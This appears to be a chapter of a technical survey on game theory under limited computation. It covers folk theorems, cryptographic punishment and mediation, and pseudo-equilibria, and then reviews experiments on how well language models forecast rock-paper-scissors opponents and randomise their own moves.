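To cooperate over many rounds, players have to notice when somebody breaks an agreement, which is usually much easier than forecasting moves. Suppose two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma agree to cooperate in every round, and each will defect forever once the other defects. A player who keeps the agreement earns 3 points per round. One who breaks it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, so breaking it gains nothing if each round counts for at least half as much as the one before. To enforce the agreement, each player only has to compare the other's last move with the agreed one.

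### Checking without forecasting

A player can verify that its partner cooperated even if it could not have forecast the partner's move. Suppose the partner has two equally helpful ways to cooperate and uses a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator to pick one in each round. The player cannot forecast the choice, but can see afterwards that it was one of the two. The player must also believe that defection would be punished, but this is a belief about one simple rule and doesn't require forecasting each move.

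Checking whether players have kept an agreement is harder if the agreement calls for random moves. If a player is supposed to flip a fair coin and shows heads, nobody can tell from that one move whether it really flipped. Agreements in the theory of repeated games therefore usually follow a fixed schedule, which makes any departure visible at once. For example, players who want one outcome 70% of the time and another 30% of the time can play the first for seven rounds and the second for three, then start again.

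The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that sufficiently patient players can reach any average of the stage game's payoffs that gives each of them at least its minmax payoff (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007, *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*). They follow a schedule that produces this average, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to its minmax payoff from then on.

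If everyone knows which round is the last, standard theory predicts that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma collapses. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Halpern and Pass show that cooperation can survive if computation lowers the players' payoffs. Suppose two players use tit-for-tat in a 100-round game where each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. Defecting in round 100 would earn a player 2 extra units, but discounting reduces that gain to about 0.00006. The player would also have to count the rounds to know when to defect. If remembering the other's last move doesn't lower a player's payoff and counting lowers it by more than 0.00006, neither player gains by abandoning tit-for-tat.

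### How two BRIAs can cooperate

These agreements work because defecting lowers later payoffs. A BRIA, the agent from the fourth section that follows hypotheses that deliver the rewards they predict, considers only the current round. It therefore learns to defect against an opponent who copies its previous move. Two BRIAs can still learn to cooperate with each other.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for BRIAs. It uses the pure maximin payoff, the highest payoff that a player can guarantee itself with a fixed move. If a distribution over pairs of moves gives each player more than its pure maximin payoff on average, then for any two sets of hypotheses, some pair of BRIAs covers those hypotheses and plays the pairs of moves with frequencies that converge to that distribution, or to one as close to it as we like.

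In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs divided by 5, defecting guarantees 0.2 and mutual cooperation pays 0.6, so the theorem covers cooperation in nearly every round. The proof has both agents draw the type of each round together. With illustrative probabilities, the draw could look like this:

| Type of round | Probability | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 96% | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.6 |
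| Agent 1 tests cooperating | 1% | Cooperates | Defects | 0 |
| Agent 1 tests defecting | 1% | Defects | Defects | 0.2 |
| Agent 2 tests cooperating | 1% | Defects | Cooperates | 1 |
| Agent 2 tests defecting | 1% | Defects | Defects | 0.2 |

Agent 1 earns 0.59 on average, so it does not overestimate its rewards if it always estimates 0.5. It rejects every hypothesis that promises more than 0.5 and must support each rejection with evidence from its own test rounds. In those rounds, agent 2 always makes the move that is worst for agent 1, so no test earns agent 1 more than 0.2. Each rejected hypothesis therefore falls short of its promise by at least 0.3 per test, and its total shortfall grows without limit, as the definition of a BRIA requires. The same is true for agent 2.

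If an opponent copies the agent's previous move, its move is fixed before the round begins, so after cooperating, the agent can defect while the opponent cooperates and receive a payoff of 1. In the construction, however, the two agents' moves in a round are correlated. Agent 2 defects in every round in which agent 1 tests defection, so the hypothesis "defect and expect 1" fails every test.

The construction works only if the hypotheses cannot forecast the test rounds. A hypothesis that could might promise a reward of 1 for defecting whenever both agents are about to cooperate, and promise nothing in test rounds. Agent 1 would keep rejecting it without ever collecting evidence against it, and so would not be a BRIA. The agents therefore need shared random bits that are independent of the hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues note that algorithmic randomness is enough, so the agents could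 compute each round's type with a rule whose output the hypotheses are too slow to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues call their folk theorem unrelated to the classical one. Their agents ignore the future, so they do not cooperate out of fear of later punishment. Their theorem also guarantees players less than the classical one does. In matching pennies with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0, any fixed move can lose, so the pure maximin is 0. Their theorem therefore allows a pair of BRIAs in which one wins 90% of the rounds. The classical theorem rules this out because the other player could win half the rounds by flipping coins.

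The BRIA theorem shows only that cooperation can occur. It also allows a pair to cooperate in 1% of rounds and defect in the rest, since this gives each agent 0.204, just above its guarantee. The agents in the proof are designed as a pair. They share random bits, aim for the same outcome and minimise each other's rewards at exactly the right times. Two agents that run the auction from the fourth section have no such arrangement, and the theorem does not predict what they would do. The criterion also lets an agent choose which rounds count as tests. Agent 1 excludes the rounds in which both cooperate, so it can reject "cooperate and expect 0.55" even though cooperating earns it 0.6 in most rounds.

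Even so, the theorem distinguishes BRIAs from low-regret learners, which always end up defecting in this game. Oesterheld and colleagues see BRIAs as a promising way to study superrationality, the idea that players who reason alike may cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

### Punishers with a shared secret

With three or more players, unpredictability can strengthen the threat that enforces an agreement. Suppose players 1 and 2 want to punish player 3. Players 1 and 2 each play A or B, while player 3 names one of these letters. Player 3 gets 0 if both punishers play the letter it did not name, and 1 otherwise.

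If the punishers choose independently, let p and q be their probabilities of playing A. Player 3 gets 0 with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) if it names A, and with probability pq if it names B. The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. Player 3 can therefore secure an expected payoff of at least 3/4, and it gets exactly 3/4 in expectation if both punishers flip fair coins.

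The punishers do better if they always play the same letter as each other and choose it by flipping a coin that player 3 can't see. Whichever letter player 3 names, it gets 0 half the time, so its expected payoff is 1/2. They cannot push this lower, because player 3 can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/2 by naming a letter at random.

Instead of sharing a new coin flip each round, the punishers can compute their letters from a shared secret seed:

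| How the punishers choose | Player 3's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Independent fair coins | 3/4 |
| Shared seed, player 3 cannot forecast the letters | 1/2 |
| Shared seed, player 3 can forecast the letters | 1 |

With unlimited computation, player 3 could learn to forecast the letters and name the right one every time. An efficient player 3 soon notices that the two letters always match, but if the generator is secure, it gains nothing noticeable from this, because the sequence looks like coin flips to anyone without the seed. The punishers know the seed, so each can check every move the other makes.

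But the punishers may not have a secret when the game begins, and player 3 sees everything they do. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, solve this problem with public-key encryption. In such a scheme, anyone can encrypt a message with a player's public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it efficiently. The players have no other channel, so they communicate through their moves. For three players, the strategy works as follows:

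1. Everyone follows the agreed schedule until somebody departs from it.
2. Each of the other two players generates a pair of keys and spells out the public key in moves, for instance with A for 0 and B for 1. One of them then draws a random seed, encrypts it with the other's public key and spells out the result.
3. From then on, both apply a pseudorandom function with this seed to the round number, and use the output to choose their punishing moves together.

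To prove that the punishment works, Halpern and colleagues compare it with an ideal one in which the punishers share true random numbers. They first replace these numbers with the output of a pseudorandom function, assuming the punishers already share its seed. They then drop that assumption and have the seed sent in encrypted form. If either change noticeably raised the punished player's payoff, a program could simulate the game many times and use the average payoff to break the pseudorandom function or the encryption.

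Sharing the seed takes time, during which player 3 goes largely unpunished. If the public keys and the encrypted seed are each about 2,000 bits long, the exchange takes about 4,000 rounds. Suppose the agreement gives player 3 an average of 0.6, which independent punishers could not enforce because they cannot hold its average below 3/4. If player 3 breaks the agreement, it gains up to about 1,600 units during the exchange and then loses 0.1 per round, so cancelling the full gain takes about 16,000 rounds of punishment. If player 3 discounts the future, the threat works as long as each round counts for at least about 99.995% as much as the one before.

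### Finding an equilibrium efficiently

Halpern and colleagues developed this strategy in response to a result about how hard it is to find an equilibrium. Repetition makes this easier for two players. According to *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026), Michael Littman and Peter Stone used the folk theorem to find equilibria of infinitely repeated two-player games in polynomial time, although finding one for a single round is PPAD-hard (at least as hard as every problem in the class PPAD, from the sixth section).

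Borgs and colleagues showed that this approach fails with three players, because even finding a player's minmax payoff is NP-hard. Their proof uses a game played on a network of points. Players 1 and 2 each name a point and one of three colours for it. Player 3 picks one of these players and guesses which point it named. Player 3 gets a payoff of 1 if the guess is right, or if players 1 and 2 gave the same point different colours or two connected points the same colour. Otherwise it gets 0.

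If the network can be coloured with three colours so that no connected points match, the two punishers can limit player 3's payoff to 1/n by both following such a colouring and picking their points at random. If not, independent punishers who spread their choices evenly must sometimes contradict each other, and player 3 can earn at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Anyone who could compute the minmax payoff accurately could therefore decide whether three colours are enough, which is an NP-hard problem.

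A shared secret removes this difficulty. The punishers can use it to name the same random point in the same colour every time, so they never contradict each other and player 3 wins only 1/n, whatever the network looks like.

Borgs and colleagues also ruled out a general shortcut for finding an equilibrium without computing minmax payoffs. They take any game and add a player called the "kibitzer", a word for an onlooker who comments on other people's play. In each round, the kibitzer picks one of the other players and suggests a different move. That player pays the kibitzer the amount the suggestion would have gained them, or receives the amount it would have lost them, and nobody gets any other payoff. For example, suppose that in matching pennies the matcher shows heads 60% of the time and the opponent flips a fair coin. The kibitzer can suggest tails to the opponent, which would have raised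 the opponent's average payoff from 0 to 0.2, so the kibitzer earns 0.2 on average.

The kibitzer can always avoid losses by picking player 1 and suggesting moves with the same probabilities that player 1 uses. If the players ever failed to play an equilibrium of the original game, the kibitzer could profit in that round and break even afterwards. So in every equilibrium of the repeated game with the kibitzer, the players play an equilibrium of the original game in each round. An efficient method for finding equilibria of three-player repeated games would therefore also find equilibria of two-player single-round games, a problem that is PPAD-hard. The result also holds for approximate equilibria.

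Halpern and colleagues accept this proof but change two of its assumptions. Borgs and colleagues let a player deviate to any strategy, even one that takes an unrealistic amount of computation, whereas Halpern and colleagues consider only efficient deviations. Halpern and colleagues also let players remember secrets between rounds, such as a private key, which the original proof does not allow. The players can then punish the kibitzer with a correlated equilibrium of the original game, which they can find efficiently by linear programming.

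With these changes, an efficient algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of players if payoffs are bounded, the players are patient enough and secure public-key encryption exists. An efficient player can gain at most 1/q(n) by deviating, where n is the number of moves available to each player and q is any chosen polynomial. The algorithm computes a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, turns it into a fixed schedule, and adds the encrypted punishment.

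Both results are correct, because they concern different kinds of equilibrium. A player with unlimited computation could break the encryption and profit from deviating. The version by Halpern and colleagues is more relevant to agents that must compute their moves in realistic time. However, it assumes public-key encryption, which is a stronger assumption than most results in the earlier sections rely on. Public-key encryption implies that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved the converse.

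To make the threat credible, Halpern and colleagues give a subgame perfect version in which the punishment lasts a limited number of rounds before everyone returns to the schedule. The players need new keys for each punishment. For every public key, some short program contains the matching private key, and a player running that program could forecast the punishers' moves. Nobody can find the program efficiently, but a subgame perfect equilibrium has to rule out profitable deviations after every history, including those in which the public key is already known. Changing the keys limits how much a player can gain by using any such program.

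### Replacing a trusted mediator

A shared secret lets punishers coordinate against a third player. In some games, two players can also gain if neither knows exactly what the other will do. In Shapley's game from the sixth section, a mediator can draw a pair of moves and tell each player only its own. This raises both players' average payoffs from 1/3 to 1/2, but both have to trust the mediator to draw fairly and keep the moves secret.

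Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, showed that two players with limited computing power can do without the mediator if they can talk freely before the game. In Shapley's game, they can replace the mediator's draw from six equally likely cells as follows:

1. The first player shuffles the list of six cells, encrypts the two moves of each cell separately and sends the list to the second player.
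2. The second player picks one of the six encrypted pairs at random. It disguises the first player's move by encrypting it afresh and sends it back. The first player decrypts it and learns what to play, but not which entry it came from.
3. The second player adds a secret random number to its own encrypted move, which this kind of encryption allows without decrypting it. The first player decrypts the sum and returns it, and the second player subtracts the number to learn its move.

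Each player also proves to the other that it has followed the steps, without revealing its secrets. Neither can influence the draw or learn more about the other's move than its own move implies. If the second player could break the encryption, it could read the list and choose a cell in which it wins.

One player might still stop after learning its own move but before the other learns theirs. The other player can respond by holding it to its minmax payoff, but this may be another threat that they would rather not carry out. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* proposes a variant that avoids such threats for some correlated equilibria.

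Players can also approach correlated equilibrium by learning from many rounds of play, as the sixth section described. The cryptographic method works even for a single round, and it lets the players agree in advance on which correlated equilibrium they want.

### Equilibrium when secrets might leak by luck

In the second section's game with doubling payoffs, a large enough prize made it worth trying to guess a secret. *Pseudo-Equilibria* gives a precise definition of equilibrium that ignores such lucky guesses.

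Suppose that a player compares its present strategy with an alternative by playing each of them m times, independently. Let Ū be the average payoff from the present strategy and Ū′ the average from the alternative. The strategies form a pseudo-Nash equilibrium if, for every player and every alternative,

Pr[Ū′ ≥ Ū] − Pr[Ū ≥ Ū′] ≤ ε.

This definition requires that the alternative not come out ahead noticeably more often than it falls behind. Suppose keeping an agreement always yields 0.6, while attacking the encryption yields 0.5 plus a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize of 10 trillion. The attack is worth 10.5 on average, so by the usual definition the player should attack. But even over a million plays, the chance of winning the prize at least once is about one in a million. The attack almost always comes out behind, so this definition does not count it as a reason to deviate.

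The definition compares averages because payoffs that no efficient test can tell apart may still differ in expected value. For example, no efficient test can distinguish a negligible chance of receiving 1 from a negligible chance of receiving −1, but their expected values have opposite signs. In ordinary games, which have no varying security level, a pseudo-Nash equilibrium is the same as a Nash equilibrium.

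The main theorem in *Pseudo-Equilibria* lets an analyst study a game as if its cryptography were perfect, for example by treating an encrypted message as a sealed envelope. Any Nash equilibrium of this ideal game becomes a pseudo-Nash equilibrium when real encryption replaces the envelopes. Under the standard definition of Nash equilibrium, even a simple conclusion may not hold after this replacement. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is an equilibrium with perfect cryptography. *Pseudo-Equilibria* gives an example in which real cryptography shifts the equilibrium to untruthful bids that exploit extremely unlikely events.

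The theorem covers cryptography that relies on facts about the world, such as the hardness of a computation, but not methods that assume most participants are honest, because whether players will follow the rules is what the analyst wants to find out. The definition also leaves out very unlikely outcomes, including disasters as well as prizes. If a one-in-a-trillion leak would be ruinous, a player may have good reason to avoid a strategy that satisfies the definition.

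## How well do language models forecast opponents and hide their own play?

The players in the previous sections follow exact mathematical rules. Nobody has such a description of how language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, choose their moves, so researchers have to measure how well the models forecast others and how predictable the models are. Most of these experiments use rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each move with equal probability wins a third of the rounds on average against any opponent, so a player who wins clearly more than that over many rounds is exploiting some pattern in the opponent's moves.

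### Fifteen bots with simple rules

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, compared four language models with people in games of 300 rounds. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B. The opponents were 15 bots from a 2024 experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. Each model played 20 games against each bot, making 90,000 choices, and received the full record of the game before every move. The models played in November and December 2025, and newer models have since replaced both Gemini models and GPT-5.1.

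Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule 90% of the time. One of the simplest goes from rock to paper, from paper to scissors and from scissors back to rock. A harder one repeats its move after a win, switches to the move that beats it after a loss, and switches to the move that loses to it after a tie. A player who knew a bot's rule could win about 90% of the rounds. In the table, the win rates for people come from Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, who analysed the same human games:

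| What the bot's next move depends on | Number of bots | People's win rate | Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own last move, or the player's | 4 | 57.9% to 66.5% | Well above chance |
| Its last move and the last result | 2 | 41.3% and 39.7% | Clearly better than people |
| Its last two moves and the last result | 1 | 34.1% | Near chance |

The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people overall, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. By the end of a game, people won about as often as these models. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it could not make good use of the game record as it grew longer.

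An ordinary program could easily forecast even the hardest of these bots. The bot's preferred move depends on its own last two moves and the player's last move, which can combine in only 27 ways. A program could remember what the bot did the last time each combination came up and predict the same move. Once it had seen all 27, it would be right more than 80% of the time. The models failed to find a short rule. The experiment does not test whether a model could forecast a cryptographically hard sequence, because none of the 15 bots computes its moves from a secret seed.

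The other eight bots adapt to the player. One, for example, counts which moves the player makes after rock, after paper and after scissors, predicts the most frequent one and plays the move that beats it. If a player has usually followed rock with paper, then after the next rock the bot will predict paper and play scissors, so the player should play rock again. All eight bots can be beaten this way, but the player has to predict what the bot will predict. People and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of the rounds against the two hardest adaptive bots, so the bots were exploiting them. The Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won slightly more than a third.

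### What the fitted programs suggest

To find out how the players had tracked their opponents, Wang and colleagues searched for short programs that predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps those that score best. Among programs that predicted almost equally well, they picked the simplest.

The programs for people, the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 all keep a table of how well each move has paid, given both players' last moves. They also keep a second table for forecasting the opponent, and these second tables differ:

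| Player | What the program counts about the opponent |
|---|---|
| People | How often it plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often it plays each move after its last move |
| GPT-5.1 | How often it plays each move after its last two moves |

Counting moves doesn't help predict a bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, because it plays all three equally often. According to their program, people can still exploit this bot, but only through the first table, by learning which moves have worked. The Gemini programs can forecast it directly. No program has a table that combines the bot's last two moves with the player's last move, which fits the finding that everyone failed against the hardest fixed-rule bot.

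The models' programs also learn from the moves they did not make. If a player shows rock and the opponent shows paper, the player can work out that scissors would have won. All the models' programs use this information to update their first table, whereas the program for people updates only the entry for the move it played. This may be another reason the better models learned faster.

None of the programs accounts for the possibility that its opponent is forecasting it, which could explain the small gains against the adaptive bots. Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, not as descriptions of what happens inside a model or a person. All the researchers worked for Google, which makes two of the models they tested.

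Cross and colleagues tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model since superseded. The agent writes down guesses about the bot's rule, such as "it plays whatever beats my last move", and scores each guess by how well it predicts the bot's moves. It won 74% to 77% of rounds against three of the simple bots. Without these steps, GPT-4o beat chance against only one of the seven fixed-rule bots.

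When Cross and colleagues told the agent the bot's rule, its win rate was above 80% against six of the seven bots. It did nearly as well when it had to pick the rule from a list of all seven. But letting it keep nine guesses at a time instead of one made little difference. This suggests that testing guesses was easier than producing them, and that the agent mostly failed because it never thought of the right rule. A BRIA from the fourth section has a similar limitation, since it can follow a good hypothesis only if that hypothesis is on its list. When the agent was given a hint to watch whether the bot's changes of move depended on the last result, its win rate rose to 67% and 72% against the two bots with such rules. Against the hardest bot, even a full description of the rule, which ran to 352 words and listed nine cases, did not help.

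### Habits that opponents can exploit

A player can also win by accident, if its habits suit the opponent's. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play 50-round games of rock-paper-scissors against each other and themselves. The models, all since superseded, were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In 63 of 126 records, a statistical test showed that the model's next move depended on whether it had just won, lost or tied. The same was true of 36 of 90 people. If the models had chosen at random, a test at the usual 5% level would have flagged only about six of their records.

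Many models had the same habit after a loss, which was to switch to the move that their last one would have beaten. GPT-4o and o1 did this after more than 70% of their losses. Zheng and colleagues also had the models play two bots that followed their rules about 80% of the time. One repeats its move after a win. The other makes the same kind of switch as the models, but after a win instead of a loss. If both players follow their habits, the second bot keeps winning:

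| Round | Bot | Model | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Scissors | Bot |
| 2 | Scissors | Paper | Bot |
| 3 | Paper | Rock | Bot |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors | Bot |

Against the first bot, the same habit helps. After that bot beats scissors with rock, it plays rock again, and the model switches to paper and wins. On average, the models finished 4.5 wins ahead of the first bot and 6.4 wins behind the second. People finished 2.0 wins ahead of the first bot. Because they adjusted to the second bot, they finished 6.4 wins ahead of it. The models' better result against the first bot is therefore weak evidence that they had forecast its moves.

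Zheng and colleagues found similar rigidity in the prisoner's dilemma. When the chance of another round rose from 0 to 75%, the share of rounds in which people cooperated rose from 9% to 38%, while the models' share rose only from 33% to 38%. Claude 3.5 almost always cooperated and DeepSeek-R1 almost never did, whatever the chance of another round.

### Following a given probability

A language model seems well suited to mixing its moves unpredictably, because it normally writes by choosing each piece of text at random, according to probabilities it computes. A setting called the temperature controls how random these choices are.

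Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate requests for each probability. When the requested probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 responses. All eight models switched abruptly from nearly always answering "0" to nearly always answering "1" as the requested probability passed 50%. Raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum made almost no difference. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

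Asking for several answers at once brought the overall frequency closer to the target but created new patterns. When asked for two answers with a 49% chance of "1", the models almost always gave "0" first and "1" second. When asked for ten answers with a 15% chance of "1", most models usually gave exactly one "1". Independent draws would produce exactly one "1" only 35% of the time, and three or more 18% of the time. An opponent who saw the first nine answers could often predict the tenth.

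In a version of matching pennies with unequal stakes, the models could work out the right mix but did not follow it. The matcher wins or loses \$1.50 when it shows heads and \$1.00 when it shows tails, so it should show heads 40% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again nearly always chose the move with the higher probability. The choices of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 varied in more complicated ways, but they did not match the right mix either.

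A newer study, *Do Language Models Mix?* (November 2026), reports the same problem. Without a randomising tool, the models it tested stuck almost entirely to one move, and longer reasoning did not help. When shown their own past choices, they alternated, filled quotas or repeated moves instead of drawing each move independently. The study also points out that someone who has played one agent could use that experience to exploit others built on the same model. An opponent that knows the model and can guess the instructions might not even need that experience, because it can put the same question to its own copy and see which move comes up.

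### Making a move from a random-looking string

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) proposed a remedy that needs no outside tool, which is to instruct the model to write a random string and then compute its choice from that string. The models usually did this by adding up the characters' numeric codes and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of options. For the string q4Zt, the codes are 113, 52, 90 and 116, which add up to 371. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so if 0 stands for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors, the model plays scissors.

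The method works because adding many slightly random characters evens out their biases. Let dᵢ be the statistical distance between the remainder of character i and a perfectly even choice among M options. If the characters are independent and M is a prime number, Misaki and Akiba show that the final choice is at most

½ · √(M − 1) · (2d₁)(2d₂)…(2dₙ)

away from an even choice. With three options and a bias of 0.25 in every character, four characters bring this down to about 0.04 and twenty to less than one in a million. Characters that a language model writes in sequence are not independent, so Misaki and Akiba prove a second bound that allows for this, using a randomly chosen hash function (a rule that scrambles the string into a number).

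They tested five models, all now superseded, by asking each for 100 separate choices and repeating this ten times. The table shows how far the observed frequencies were from the requested ones. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the frequencies match exactly, multiplied here by 1,000:

| Source of the choices | 30% heads, plain request | 30% heads, with string | Even rock-paper-scissors, plain request | Even rock-paper-scissors, with string |
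|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 | 136.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 60.6 | 7.1 |
| o4-mini | 86.1 | 13.1 | 67.1 | 10.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 | 104.6 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 106.3 | 5.0 |
| Random-number generator | 1.9 | – | 3.4 | – |

GPT-4o's first score, 117.3, is exactly what a player would get by always answering tails. With the string, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 came about as close to the target as the random-number generator did. The generator's scores are above zero because 100 draws rarely match the target exactly.

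Misaki and Akiba then tried the method against ten strong rock-paper-scissors bots from Kaggle, a website for programming competitions. These bots look for patterns in the full record of a 100-round match. The model's average score was close to zero when it used the string. It did worse when it was only told to play randomly, and it lost consistently when it could choose freely.

The model did not see the record of the match, which made it easier to hide its play. It could not alternate or compensate for earlier moves, so the main pattern the bots could exploit was any preference for some moves over others. A hundred rounds are also too few to reveal a small bias, because luck typically moves the score of such a match by about eight points even when both players choose at random.

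Like the bots in the forecasting experiments, these opponents looked for fairly simple patterns, so a score near zero against them does not show that a model's moves are as hard to forecast as the output of a secure generator. A player using the shift register from the second section might also score near zero over 100 rounds against them, although the right algorithm would soon predict every move it makes.

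The string can also be predictable. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-27B often began its supposedly random strings with the same characters, "K7mP9xQ2". The final choice can still be unpredictable if the rest of the string varies enough, but a model that uses only the first few characters would keep making the same move. Misaki and Akiba saw this kind of failure in QwQ-32B.

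They also had a model write strings at a temperature of zero, which removes the random draws. The strings became harder to compress as the model reasoned for longer. But without random draws, the string depends only on the model and its instructions, so an opponent with copies of both could in principle reproduce it.

### Calling a random-number tool

A model that can run programs can randomise more simply by calling a random-number generator. *Do Language Models Mix?* tested this and found that every model closely followed the probabilities it was given when it had a randomising tool. Yang and Zhang had also reported that models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the right frequencies when asked to use code, but they did not publish the data.

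The tool's randomness then matters more than the model's. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) let models such as Gemini write and run Python code. The models wrote similar code every time and usually did not set a seed. According to the paper, this can make the results less random if the system picks seeds from a small set. Python normally takes a new seed from the operating system when a program sets none, so this is mainly a risk if the system that runs the code starts from the same saved state each time.

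Python's standard generator, which was designed for simulations, has another weakness. An opponent who sees enough of its raw output can solve for its internal state and predict the rest, much as with a shift register. Using a new, unpredictable seed for every move prevents this, as does using a cryptographic generator, which Python also provides. None of these studies had an opponent try to break the generator.

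### Deciding to randomise

A tool helps only if the model decides to use it. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separated this decision from the ability to produce random moves. In its game, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and races each horse once. The faster horse in each race earns a point for its player, and a tie gives each player half a point. If one player races its horses in random order, each horse is equally likely to face any of the opponent's horses, so both players can expect 3.5 points whatever order the opponent chooses. Random order is therefore an equilibrium strategy.

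Before every race, the system privately offered each model a randomly drawn horse, which the model could use or ignore. Yang tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all now superseded by newer ones. The two weaker models mostly ignored the offer, whatever the instructions said. The three stronger ones used it more often when the instructions told them that random choice was the equilibrium, especially when they played each other. Against weaker models, they tended to stop randomising and instead exploit their opponents' patterns, which is sensible against a predictable player.

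The experiment cannot fully distinguish a model that decides to randomise from one that takes whatever horse the system offers, because both would look the same. In a stricter test, the system could offer a horse that was openly not random to see whether the model still took it.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, some models declined to use the randomising tool more often as their own prize for one move rose. In equilibrium, this is a mistake. Suppose the matcher gets 9 if both players show heads, 1 if both show tails and nothing otherwise, while the opponent gets 1 whenever the coins differ. The matcher should still show heads half the time, because the opponent could exploit any other mix. Only the opponent should respond to the larger prize, by showing heads 10% of the time. People make the same mistake in experiments, and an opponent who expects the matcher to favour heads can profit by showing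 tails.
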